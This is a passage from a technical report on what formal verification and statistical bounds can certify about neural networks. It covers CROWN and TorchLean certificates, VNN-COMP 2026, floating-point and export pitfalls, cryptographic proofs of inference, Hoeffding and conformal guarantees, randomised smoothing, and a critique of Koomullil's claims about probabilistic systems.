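CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of how each value depends on the input. It encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. On this region,

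αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

for any α between 0 and 1. Subtracting 0.5x from each part gives

(α − 0.5)x ≤ y ≤ 0.5.

The upper bound is now exact. The lower bound depends on α. It is −0.5 when α is 0 or 1, and 0, the exact value, when α is 0.5. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good values of α, and β-CROWN adds case splitting. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines the two.

These bounds can show that a property holds but not that it fails. For example, intervals can't prove that y stays below 1, although it does. The methods suit certificates because finding a good α may take a long search, while a checker given α only has to repeat simple arithmetic.

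### What TorchLean checks

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) brings these methods into Lean. It represents a network as a graph of operations such as matrix multiplication and ReLU. It can evaluate the same graph with exact real numbers, with a model of floating-point arithmetic written in Lean, or with intervals. George and colleagues prove in Lean that the bounds computed by the core interval method contain the true output.

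TorchLean's interval bounds proved none of 30 robustness queries about networks that recognise handwritten digits, and its CROWN bounds proved 6. An α-CROWN program running outside Lean reported that 13 of the 30 were safe.

George and colleagues describe the six results as "Lean-verified", but the Lean kernel did not check a theorem about any of the six networks. Instead, a program written in Lean checked them by repeating the bound calculations. To save time, the program uses Lean's built-in floating-point numbers. These have no definition in Lean's logic, so the kernel can't check proofs about calculations that use them. The general soundness theorem concerns an idealised version of the calculation.

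TorchLean can also import results from α,β-CROWN, and how much Lean checks depends on the file format. In the stronger format, the file contains the bounds for every step and the chosen values of α, and Lean repeats each step and compares the results. TorchLean's documentation page *Verification Certificates* describes a weaker format, in which α,β-CROWN divides the input region into small boxes and exports, for each box, a lower bound on the output and the threshold it must exceed. Lean checks that each box lies inside the whole region, that the dimensions match, and that a lower bound exceeds its threshold in every box marked as verified. Lean does not recalculate the bounds, so a supplier could enter any number above the threshold and the file would pass. For this reason, the page states that the solver remains trusted.

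The page also doesn't discuss whether the small boxes fill the region, and it lists no check for this. The exporter calculates the region from the boxes themselves, by taking their lowest and highest coordinates. Suppose the intended region is a square with sides of 1, and the file contains only two boxes with sides of 0.1, in opposite corners. The calculated region would be the full square and both boxes would lie inside it, but they would cover only 2% of it. The covering proof in Imandra rules out this kind of gap. Without a similar check in TorchLean, even a correct bound for every box wouldn't prove the property. Adding one looks much easier than recalculating the bounds.

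### The 2026 competition and the largest networks

α,β-CROWN came first in VNN-COMP 2026. On the regular benchmarks, it reported that a property held in 1,982 cases, and the rules did not require a certificate for any of them. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such certificates as a longer-term goal.

Instead, the competition relies on penalties. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. If one tool reports that a property holds and another produces a valid counterexample, the first is wrong. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. They also included some benchmarks with known answers, to catch faulty tools.

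Penalties can't show whether the reasoning behind an answer was sound. A tool called SobolBox samples many inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer says this is not a proof. SobolBox reported that 204 properties held, and the organisers recorded only two incorrect results for it. Most of its answers may well have been true, but a customer who needs a guarantee would want to tell them apart from proved ones, and a certificate would make that possible. A certificate would also help with Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, which its developers made in two months with Claude Code. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for it, but few people are likely to read all of its code.

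The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Parameter count is a poor guide to what verifiers can handle, because the difficulty depends on how many ReLUs can switch between active and inactive inside the input region. Some VGG16 queries change a single pixel, which barely affects most units, while others change all 150,528 input values.

Smaller networks can be harder to verify. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify, yet α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness queries about them, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. One of these classifiers was right on 83.5% of ordinary test images, but provably right on only 66.0% when every pixel could change by 2 parts in 255. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the input, can work on larger networks but gives a statistical guarantee instead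 of a proof.

Language models are even harder to verify. Their attention multiplies values that both depend on the input, so splitting on ReLUs doesn't make the model linear. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. They study models such as GPT-2 one layer at a time, and construct a separate input region for each layer instead of following one region through the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gets a little further with GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Its method follows the input region through the whole first layer and then certifies the attention step in the second. There it certified 47.9% of queries about very small changes, while CROWN certified 0.2%.

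The open encoder in Koomullil's rewording experiment is about the size of GPT-2, so current tools can't prove that it keeps a score above 0.65 for every input in a useful region. Such a statement may often be false anyway. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed the language model's next-word prediction 21% of the time. The other encoder in Koomullil's experiment, from OpenAI, isn't public, so outsiders couldn't verify it with these tools even if the tools scaled.

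### The verified model and the running model

Most verification methods assume exact real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of every operation. In the one-ReLU example, the score provably never exceeds 0.3 in exact arithmetic. But in the usual double-precision format, 0.4 − 0.1 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, so a program that tests whether the score exceeds 0.3 will report that it does. The weaker claim that the score stays below 0.31 is safe because its margin of 0.01 is far larger than the rounding error.

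Rounding errors can be much larger than this. In single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 has no effect, because the available numbers around that size are 8 apart. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A network containing such a sum can behave differently depending on the order in which the hardware adds the terms. Ordinary training rarely produces such an extreme sum, but a malicious supplier could insert one.

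As George and colleagues recount, Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that attackers can exploit numerical error to defeat robustness claims about verified networks. Szász and colleagues argued in 2025 that a verifier that is sound for the real-number network can be unsound for the floating-point network that people deploy.

The problem also affects the competition. Its earlier rules allowed counterexamples to violate the constraints slightly to allow for rounding, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another submitted a counterexample that was accepted. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample has to satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise tools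 that gave the opposite answer. This is a fair way to score a competition, but it doesn't establish whether the property holds on a customer's machine.

One remedy is to reason about floating-point arithmetic directly. TorchLean includes a model of single-precision arithmetic that specifies every bit of each result, and George and colleagues prove that its basic operations round correctly as long as nothing overflows. But one stage of a robot-control experiment took 1,212 seconds with this model, roughly 80,000 times as long as the approximately 0.015 seconds it took in ordinary Python. Whether a particular chip matches the model must also be established separately.

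Networks usually run on graphics processors, where thousands of additions happen in parallel and their order may vary between runs. TorchLean can call code that runs on these processors, but that code is unverified, and its agreement with the Lean definitions is a named assumption supported by tests. *ProofWright* (2025) uses AI agents to prove properties of AI-written graphics-processor code, including that it is free of memory errors and computes the intended function. Companies often round a network's weights to save memory, so the rounded network differs slightly from the one they trained. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) studies how to bound the effect of that rounding.

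Mistakes can also occur before any arithmetic. Verifiers often read a network from an exported file, and some export tools create that file by recording the operations of a single run. If a model treats long texts differently from short ones and the recorded run used a short text, the file will lack the branch for long texts. The verifier may then prove a theorem that holds for the exported network but not for the one in use. TorchLean avoids this when a network is defined in Lean from the start, but most networks aren't.

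### Proving which model produced a score

A customer may have a proof about a certain network and receive a score of 0.87 that the supplier computed with a different network that is cheaper to run, or simply made up. Attaching a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, doesn't help much. The hash identifies the file but doesn't show that the file was used to compute the score, so the supplier could attach the same hash to any other score.

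A cryptographic proof of inference makes that connection. The supplier first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash in that the supplier cannot later swap in different weights. For an input x, the supplier then delivers a score y and a proof of the statement

there are weights W that match the commitment, and running the network with W on x gives y.

In a zero-knowledge version, the customer learns nothing else about the weights. A company such as OpenAI could use this to show that a score came from its published encoder without releasing the weights.

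The proof can be much shorter than the computation, because most of a network's work is matrix multiplication, which the random-vector test from 1977 can check without repeating the multiplication. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime near 2⁶⁴ instead of modulo 2, a wrong product passes less than once in a billion billion trials. Practical systems combine such tests and derive the random choices from a hash of the supplier's own messages, so that the supplier can't choose them. Unlike a Lean proof, the result has a tiny chance of error and depends on cryptographic assumptions.

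These systems use whole numbers modulo a prime, so the supplier has to convert the network's weights and values to whole numbers. The proof applies to the converted network. This removes the doubt about floating-point hardware, provided the supplier delivers the converted network's score and not a slightly different score from its usual graphics processors.

The main obstacle is that generating a proof still takes the supplier orders of magnitude more computing than running the network, although the customer can check the proof quickly. To score a claim with 15 elements against 50 passages, an encoder has to process 65 texts. If each proof took 1,000 times as much computing as a run, proving all the embeddings would take as much as processing 65,000 texts. When the weights are public, the customer can run the encoder again and compare the scores, which takes far less computing.

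A proof of inference shows that a score came from the network the supplier committed to, but it doesn't show that the network is good. The supplier may have committed to a bad network, or may have tried twenty wordings of the claim and proved only the run that scored 0.87. The customer can prevent this selective reporting by fixing the passages and the wording of the claim before the supplier computes anything.

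## Can a proof assistant certify how often a classifier is right?

The usual way to evaluate a network is to run it on cases with known answers and count the mistakes. Statistical theorems relate these mistakes to the ones the network will make later. A proof assistant can check such a theorem, but applying it to a particular network is harder because the theorem's conditions concern how the test cases were collected, which Lean cannot verify.

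### A test on 1,000 cases

Suppose a classifier decides whether a passage discloses a claim element. A company tests it on 1,000 expert-labelled pairs of passages and claim elements, and it gets 40 wrong, an observed error rate of 4%. The true error rate, over all the pairs the classifier will be used on, could be higher if the company was lucky with its sample.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the effect of luck. If the n test cases are independent draws from the population, and the company fixed the classifier before drawing them, then

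P(true error rate ≥ observed error rate + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

For n = 1,000, the right side equals 5% when ε = √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 0.039. The upper limit at 95% confidence is therefore 4% + 3.9% = 7.9%.

The 95% describes how often the sampling method gives a correct limit, not the probability that the true error rate is below 7.9%. The true error rate is a fixed number that either is below 7.9% or is not. If many companies each drew 1,000 cases and calculated a limit this way, at most 5% of them, in the long run, would get a limit that was too low. The theorem is still true for those companies, and they cannot tell from their data that their limit is too low.

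Hoeffding's inequality also gives a conservative limit, because it uses very little information about the errors. The Clopper–Pearson method uses the exact binomial distribution and gives a limit of about 5.2% for the same 40 errors.

### Four assumptions outside the proof

A Lean certificate for the 7.9% bound could contain the general theorem, which has to be proved only once, and the 1,000 outputs with their labels. The kernel could then count the 40 disagreements and check that e^(−2 × 1,000 × 0.039²) is less than 0.05. The theorem's other conditions would remain hypotheses, and any of them could be false without changing the numbers in the certificate.

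The cases may not be independent. Suppose the 1,000 pairs come from 25 datasheets, with 40 pairs from each, and the classifier gets all 40 pairs from one datasheet wrong and every other pair right. If the classifier always succeeds or fails on a whole datasheet, the company has in effect tested 25 cases and found one error, and Hoeffding's limit on the error rate is 28.5%.

The test cases may also come from a different population than the customer's cases. A classifier that is wrong on 2% of electronics patents and 22% of chemistry patents has a 4% error rate if a tenth of the test cases are chemistry. A customer whose cases are half chemistry will see a 12% error rate.

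The theorem gives an upper limit on how often the classifier disagrees with the experts' labels, whether or not those labels are right. If the experts would mislabel 2% of the population, the limit on the classifier's error rate rises from 7.9% to 9.9%.

Finally, the company may have tuned the classifier on the test cases. In the extreme case, a classifier that has memorised all 1,000 answers makes no errors, so the formula gives a limit of 3.9% even if the classifier guesses on everything else. More commonly, a company tries 100 versions and reports the best. It can correct for this by dividing the 5% chance of failure among the versions, giving each 0.05%, but the correction works only if the company discloses all 100. The limit for a version with 40 errors is then 10.2%.

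A customer can avoid some of these problems by running the test itself. If the supplier first publishes a commitment to the network's weights, and the customer then draws cases at random from its own files, the supplier cannot have tuned the network on those cases. The customer still has to label the cases correctly.

### Guarantees from the training data

Dividing the chance of failure among all the networks that training could have produced can also bound the error rate without a separate test. If there are N of these networks, the right side of Hoeffding's inequality becomes N × e^(−2nε²), and the result holds for whichever one training produces. Such theorems are called generalisation bounds.

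Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, proved such a bound in Rocq. Their theorem assumes nothing about the training program, so they could apply it to networks trained with ordinary software. They tried it on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 240,000 training images and 40,000 test images:

| Bits per weight | Accuracy on training images | Guarantee from training images | Accuracy on test images | Guarantee from test images |
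|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.5% | 77% | 92.6% | 91% |
| 16 | 95.8% | 53% | 95.7% | 94% |

The network with 16-bit weights is more accurate but has a much weaker guarantee from the training images. Its weights take up 127,104 bits, so N is 2 to the power 127,104, compared with 2 to the power 15,944 for the other network. The guarantee from the test images doesn't depend on N, and with 40,000 images and a margin of 1.6 percentage points, its chance of failure is only about one in a billion.

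A separate test is therefore much better when labelled data are available. Bagnall and Stewart say the training-data bound can be useful when data are scarce, and point out that reusing a test set can make its results unreliable. They acknowledge that the bound is unrealistic for networks with many more parameters than training examples.

Counting networks also fails when the weights can be any real numbers, because N is then infinite. Rademacher complexity offers a replacement. It assigns each case in the sample a random sign, +1 or −1, and measures how closely the best-fitting function in a class can match those signs on average. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, a paper that first appeared as a preprint in 2025, proved the standard bound in Lean. For functions with values between −b and b,

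P(largest gap ≥ 2R + ε) ≤ e^(−nε² / 2b²),

where R is the Rademacher complexity and the largest gap is the greatest difference, for any function in the class, between its average on the sample and its average over the population.

This still doesn't give a useful figure for most large networks. If a class of networks can produce every possible pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample, R is at least 1/2, so the bound allows a gap of 100 percentage points. Networks large enough to memorise their training data can do this unless their weights are further restricted.

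In the Lean theorem, Sonoda and colleagues give the sample a product measure, written μⁿ, which by definition makes the n cases independent draws from one distribution. The theorem has no separate hypothesis called "independence", so a reader who checks only the named hypotheses will miss this assumption. An axiom audit will not list it either.

Formal statistics has grown quickly since *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019), which concerned classifiers that compare one number with a threshold. Its libraries differ in how much they prove. In *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, Coretto (2026) reports that the StatLean library covers conformal prediction but assumes 44 axioms, most of them standard results stated without proof. Another library, described in Reservoir's *StatsMLlib*, has 90 modules and adds no axioms.

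Formalisation is useful here partly because it forces people to write down their conditions. Coretto formalised five classical results in statistics and found that they needed 32 mathematical conditions. The original sources stated 22 of these and left 9 implicit. The remaining condition exposed a gap in a standard proof, which applied a law of large numbers at a point that depended on the data. The usual version of the law does not cover that case, but statisticians already knew how to repair the gap.

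### Conformal prediction

A company can also let the classifier return a set of several answers when it is unsure. Conformal prediction sizes these sets so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces the method to Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the 1990s.

Suppose a company uses a model that gives probabilities that a passage supports a claim, contradicts it, or does neither. The company sets aside 99 labelled cases, called calibration cases, that played no part in training. For each one, it calculates a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. It then takes the 90th smallest score as a threshold.

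If the threshold is 0.80, the set for a new passage contains every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives "supports" a probability of 0.55, "neither" 0.30 and "contradicts" 0.15, the set contains "supports" and "neither".

The nonconformity score of the new case's right answer is unknown, but together with the 99 calibration scores it makes 100 numbers. If the cases are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the right answer exactly when the new score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, that is, when its rank is 90 or lower. The probability of that is 90/100.

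*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the same proof for any number of calibration cases. For n cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the score with rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With ties, the coverage rate can be higher than the target but not lower, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) shows by breaking ties at random. With fewer than nine calibration cases, the rank is larger than n, so the set must contain every possible answer.

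The proof holds even if the model is inaccurate. A model that produced its three probabilities at random would also reach 90%, but its sets would contain 2.7 of the three answers on average, so they would be nearly useless.

The 90% is an average over many possible calibration sets, and the company has only one. If the cases are independent and there are no ties, the coverage rate for a single set of 99 follows a beta distribution, a result that Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, use and extend. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is

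√(0.9 × 0.1 / 101) ≈ 0.03,

or about 3 percentage points. There is a 6% chance that the company's coverage rate is below 85%. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation would be about 1 point.

A cautious company can use a higher threshold. With the 95th smallest of the 99 scores, the chance that its own coverage rate is below 90% is 2.5%, though the sets will usually be larger. This guarantee needs independent cases because, as *Learn then Bet* (2026) notes, exchangeability alone does not generally ensure coverage for one given calibration set. The coverage rate is still an average over new cases, and a guarantee for each individual case is impossible without further assumptions.

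### What Lean has checked about conformal prediction

A survey of formal methods for fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026, in *SoK*) classifies conformal prediction as a boundary case because it falls outside strict definitions of formal methods but produces results that others can check independently. Some recent papers on conformal prediction also include Lean proofs.

Yang and colleagues study multi-stage decisions in which each stage considers only the cases that passed the previous one. Their appendix lists how much of each claim Lean has checked. Lean's kernel has fully checked the rule for the smallest usable number of calibration cases, which gives the figure of nine above. For the main coverage theorem, it has checked the algebra, but exchangeability is assumed as a named hypothesis. The proofs use only Lean's three usual axioms. Yang and colleagues state that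 the paper as a whole is not fully verified.

The hypothesis combines a mathematical claim with an empirical one. The mathematical claim is that if all the cases are independent draws from one population, the calibration cases that reach a later stage are exchangeable with a new case that also reaches it. Yang and colleagues prove this on paper, and somebody could formalise the proof. The empirical claim is that the cases in use are independent draws from one population, which no proof can establish.

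The mathematical claim depends on fresh calibration cases at each stage. In one example, a company uses the same 40 cases for two stages, each with a target of 50%, so a new case should pass both at least 25% of the time. The actual rate is 10/41, or 24.4%, because the calibration case that sets the first threshold automatically passes the first stage, while a new case may not. The shortfall is small here, but it can be much larger if the company also refits its model to the reused cases. In a simulated inventory system with three stages, fresh cases for each stage gave a rate of 81.98% against a target of 81.82%.

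The other claim failed in an experiment that Mittal and Gupta (2026) report in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*. They calibrated a model that predicts what a robot's camera will record next, using a mix of recorded movements in which small ones were more common. They then tested it on a mix in which large ones were more common. The robot and the model stayed the same, but the nominal 90% prediction sets contained the actual outcome only 55.0% of the time.

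They corrected this by giving more weight to the kinds of calibration cases that were more common in the new mix. With weights estimated from data, the rate rose to 90.9%. However, after weighting, the 500 calibration cases carried only about as much information as 73 unweighted ones. The method also assumes that a given movement leads to the same outcomes as before, and that the calibration cases include every kind of movement in the new mix.

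Mittal and Gupta checked part of their argument in Lean. They assumed the general theorem about weighted conformal prediction and proved results about how errors in the weights reduce the coverage rate. The guarantee based on the accuracy of their weight estimator was valid but not very informative, since it promised only 66.5% coverage where they observed 90.9%.

### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also support claims about robustness. Randomised smoothing builds a smoothed classifier, which runs the original classifier on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise added to each input number has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the original classifier returns "cat" for at least 90% of noisy copies of an image. Then the smoothed classifier returns "cat" for every image within a distance of 0.64 from that image. The distance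 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input numbers.

The 0.64 comes from the worst possible arrangement of the classes. For a given probability of "cat", a small shift of the input lowers that probability most when a flat boundary separates "cat" from everything else and the input moves straight towards it. In a normal distribution, 90% of the values lie below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the boundary is 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 away. An input that moves exactly that far lands on the boundary, where "cat" has a probability of one half, so "cat" still has a majority after any smaller move.

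This argument works for a network of any size, because it only requires running the network. But the 90% probability has to be estimated from samples. If 940 of 1,000 noisy copies come out as "cat", Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit of 90.1% at 95% confidence, which is just enough for a radius of 0.64. An unlucky sample could make the certificate wrong. A company that certified 1,000 images this way should allow for as many as 50 false certificates, so it would normally choose a much higher confidence level.

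The conditions are easier to meet than in the patent example, because the company generates the noise itself and so can make the draws independent, and it doesn't need labels. It should choose the class to certify before drawing the 1,000 copies, for the same reason it shouldn't tune a classifier on its test cases. A dishonest supplier could still redraw the noise until the count looked good. The recipient can prevent this by choosing the starting value for the random number generator after the supplier has committed to the network and the image. A proof assistant can check the arithmetic and the theorem about the radius, but not how the supplier obtained the count.

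The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs of the network for each answer. Whoever deploys it must estimate the most common answer from a finite number of noisy copies of the input, which adds another small chance of error.

### Universal and statistical guarantees

Neural-network verifiers prove universal statements, which hold for every input in a region. Statistical guarantees allow exceptions, but they can cover something that the universal statements leave out:

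| Method | What the guarantee covers | Can an unlucky sample make it false? | Does it concern the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network verification | Every input in a region | No | No |
| Randomised smoothing | Every input within a radius | Yes | No |
| Test with Hoeffding's bound | The average over a population | Yes | Yes, through the labels |
| Conformal prediction | The average over calibration sets and new cases | No, the average includes unlucky samples | Yes, through the labels |

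The difference matters most when somebody can choose the inputs. A classifier with a true error rate of 4% can be wrong on every input from an opponent who has learned which passages confuse it. The bound of 7.9% would still be correct, because it applies only to cases drawn at random. A universal proof also covers the opponent's inputs if they lie in the region, but only a test provides evidence that the classifier's answers are usually right.

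Proof and statistics can work together. The previous section described an image classifier that was provably right on 66.0% of test images, meaning that it gave the labelled class and no pixel change within a small limit, even one chosen by an opponent, could alter that answer. If that figure came from 10,000 independent images, Hoeffding's inequality would give a lower limit of 64.8%, at 95% confidence, on the share of new images from the same population for which the classifier is provably right in this sense.

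### Bounding the error of Lean as a judge

Statistical bounds can also apply when people use Lean to judge answers written in ordinary language. A language model solves a mathematics problem, another model translates the answer into a Lean statement, and the system treats the answer as correct if a prover finds a proof of that statement. The translation can be wrong even if Lean's kernel is faultless. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, tried to bound the error rate of the whole process with a method called CovCAL.

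The experiment used 378 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. A model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the system grouped solutions with the same answer and tried to prove the four most common answers. It proved at least one answer for only 28% of the problems. The proved answer was right 96% of the time when at least three quarters of the 32 solutions had proved answers, but only 20% of the time when fewer than a quarter did. The 20% figure comes from only about ten problems.

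A manual audit of 45 examples suggested that only about 43% of the proved statements expressed the original problem. For one problem whose answer was 129, Lean had proved only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129. A statistical bound accounts for such failures because it is based on comparing final answers with the answer key, so a wrong answer counts as an error whether the fault lies in the translation or elsewhere.

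CovCAL accepts a proved answer only if enough of the 32 solutions led to well-formed Lean statements, enough of them had proved answers, and the proved answer was sufficiently more common than any unproved answer. The goal was to show, with 95% confidence, that at most 15% of accepted answers were wrong. Bourigault and colleagues tested 125 combinations of cut-offs for these three measures in two ways.

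The first method compares all 125 combinations on 151 calibration problems, so it must divide the 5% chance of failure among them, which leaves 0.04% for each. At that level, even a combination with no errors needs 49 accepted answers to meet the goal, but Lean had proved an answer for only about 42 problems in a typical set of 151. The method failed on all 20 random divisions of the data. The second method chooses one combination on a separate set of problems and tests only that one on the calibration set. This requires only 19 accepted answers if none is wrong, and the method succeeded on 12 of the 20 divisions.

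A better translator made more difference than the choice of method. Using Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model trained for Lean proofs, as the translator raised the share of problems with a proved answer from 28% to 79%. The first method then succeeded on 17 of the 20 divisions and accepted about 48% of the problems, and 98% of the accepted answers were right. A version with four times as many parameters did slightly worse, succeeding on 13 divisions.

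These results come from one benchmark, and all 20 divisions use the same model outputs, so they are not independent experiments. The bound also requires future problems to come from the same population as the calibration problems.

The larger doubt is whether Lean helped much. The model's most common answer was right on 91% of all the problems. A rule that used only the model's confidence accepted answers to 89% of the problems, and 97% of those answers were right. One could bound that rule's error rate in the same way, without translating anything into Lean. Proofs might help more on problems where a model is often confident and wrong, but MATH-500 has too few of those to test this well.

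## Which guarantees are impossible for a probabilistic system?

Koomullil's patent paper contains three propositions, about valid certificates, the combination of separate scores, and repeatable outputs. He concludes that no probabilistic system can provide these "through any degree of engineering improvement". His follow-up paper restates the propositions and adds a conjecture that, without labelled data, a system cannot prove its own scores are calibrated.

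All four propositions contain some truth, but half of the one about combining scores is false, and fairly ordinary engineering gets around much of what he says about certificates and repeatability. Statisticians have proved more serious limits, which matter to anyone who wants to know the probability that a particular pair of texts matches.

### Certificates from a sampler

In the patent paper, Koomullil states that a system whose output is a random sample cannot guarantee a valid certificate. He argues that Lean either accepts or rejects a certificate, so a system that produces an acceptable one with probability p fails with probability 1 − p.

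This assumes that p is less than 1, which isn't true of every sampler. A program that picks at random between (83, 97) and (97, 83) always outputs a valid certificate that 8,051 is composite. Koomullil's compiled generator also turns any scores between 0 and 1 into a valid certificate of claim coverage. If a language model chose the scores at random within that range, the certificate would be random but always valid.

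The follow-up paper adds the missing condition, and Koomullil now says that a sampler cannot guarantee a valid certificate if it has some chance of producing an invalid one. This is true by definition, but it still matters when a language model writes a Lean proof and nobody runs Lean on it.

Suppose a model writes a valid proof on 30% of its attempts, independently each time. A system that releases only the proofs Lean accepts will never release an invalid one, barring faults in the checker. With 20 attempts, it has a 0.7²⁰ chance, or about 0.08%, of releasing nothing. Koomullil accepts this and says the proposition means only that the guarantee has to come from the checker. But adding a checker is an engineering improvement, and the combined system is still probabilistic.

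The proposition also doesn't apply to models that don't sample, such as the encoder that returns 0.87 each time it receives the same two texts. Verifiers such as Marabou can prove that a small network's output stays within a range for every input in a region. Koomullil's comparison of methods is therefore too sweeping in limiting machine learning to statistical guarantees and ruling out guarantees for all valid inputs. The obstacle to proving the same for a large encoder is the amount of computation required, not randomness.

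### Ten conditions at 95% each

Suppose a patent claim has ten elements and a product contains each one with probability 0.95. If the elements are independent, the probability that the product contains all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. But they may not be independent, and then multiplying can give the wrong answer. Koomullil points out that having a screen and having a battery are logically unrelated, yet phones tend to have both.

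Without independence, one can still find limits. All the conditions together cannot hold more often than the least likely of them, which gives an upper limit. For the lower limit, add up the probabilities that each condition fails. The sum counts every case with a failure at least once, so the probability of at least one failure cannot be larger than the sum. For conditions with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, this gives

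max(0, 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)]) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits. For ten conditions at 0.95 each, they are 0.50 and 0.95.

If each of ten elements is missing from five of 100 products, the number of products with all ten can be as high as 95 or as low as 50. It is 95 if the same five products lack every element, and 50 if each element is missing from a different five. The ten separate probabilities are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only those probabilities can be right in both. This is the probabilistic half of Koomullil's proposition, and it is correct.

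A kernel can easily check a proof of the interval, because the derivation uses only elementary rules of probability. The ten probabilities would still be assumptions in the certificate. A company could also use the limits to work out how sure it must be of each element. To be at least 90% sure of all ten without assuming anything about how they are related, it needs to be 99% sure of each.

In the memory-module example, the 15 scores under the broad reading have an average of 0.838 and a minimum of 0.77. If we treat them as probabilities, the same limits put the chance that the product has every element between 0 and 77%, and at most about 7% if the elements are independent. Claim coverage is 82.3%, which is above the upper limit, so it could not be the probability of infringement even if every score were perfectly calibrated. Koomullil says that it isn't that probability, but a reader could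 easily mistake it for one.

Knowing how the elements depend on one another can narrow the interval. Suppose a product can have each element in a chain only if it has all the earlier ones. For example, it can't have memory devices mounted on a circuit board without the board. If ten elements form one such chain, the product has all of them exactly when it has the last, so the probability that it has all ten is 0.95. With two separate chains of five, only the last element of each matters, and the probability is between 0.90 and 0.95. Koomullil is right that the dependency graph contains useful information about the joint probability, but his claim-coverage formula doesn't use it this way.

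### The minimum score and the all-elements rule

The other half of the proposition concerns fixed scores instead of probabilities. Koomullil claims that no formula based only on the separate scores, such as a weighted sum, product or minimum, can follow the all-elements rule, because these formulas ignore the dependency graph.

Two elements and a threshold of 0.65 are enough to test this:

| Scores | Do both elements pass? | Average | Product | Minimum |
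|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.80 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 and 0.60 | No | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 and 0.64 | No | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The average is the same in the first two rows, but the rule gives different answers for them. The product has the same problem in the first and third rows. The claim is still false, because the minimum is at least 0.65 exactly when every score is, so it follows the rule for any number of elements and any dependencies.

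Koomullil's proof compares two sets of scores that differ in one element, which scores 0 in one set and passes in the other. He argues that a formula that doesn't use the graph cannot account for how this failure should also cancel the elements that depend on the failed one. That is true, but it doesn't change the result. Under the all-elements rule, one missing element already means that there is no infringement, and the minimum of the scores is 0 without using the graph.

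Other parts of the same paper support the minimum. Koomullil's freedom-to-operate procedure checks the elements one at a time, and he explains why this is enough. If every best match reaches the threshold, the elements with no dependencies keep their scores and pass. The elements that depend directly on them then keep their scores and pass too, and so on through the graph. He also includes a condition about dependencies in his definition of "full coverage", then notes that it is redundant.

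The minimum can follow the rule even when claim coverage does not. For example, Koomullil's 70% cut-off would accept the memory module that does not translate memory commands, but the minimum for that module is 0.

In the follow-up paper, Koomullil limits the main statement to functions that are "symmetric in marginals", meaning that the order of the separate probabilities does not matter. He now claims only that such a function cannot give the probability that all the conditions hold. This is correct whenever the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits differ, even for functions that are not symmetric.

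He adds, however, that a related result compiles in Lean by checking a finite number of cases. He says it shows that every "flat" function disagrees with the all-elements rule somewhere. If "flat" includes all symmetric functions and the rule is the usual one, this has no sound proof, because the minimum is symmetric and matches the rule everywhere. The compiled theorem must therefore cover a narrower set of functions or use a different rule, but his English description doesn't make clear which.

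A symmetric function of the element scores still cannot reproduce claim coverage, if that is the target instead of the legal rule. Suppose two elements have equal weights and the second depends on the first. Scores of 0.90 and 0.60, in that order, give claim coverage of 75%. If the scores are swapped, the first element fails and the second element's 0.90 no longer counts, so claim coverage is 30%. A symmetric function returns the same number in both cases. This result applies to Koomullil's formula, not to patent law.

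### How often sampled outputs repeat

The proposition about repeatability has a short derivation. If a system produces output y with probability p(y), two independent runs both produce y with probability p(y)². Adding this up over all outputs gives the probability that the runs agree, so

P(the runs differ) = 1 − Σ p(y)².

For a model that answers "yes" with probability 0.87 and "no" with probability 0.13, this gives the 23% calculated at the start of the report. Collision entropy expresses the same quantity in bits:

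H₂ = −log₂ Σ p(y)².

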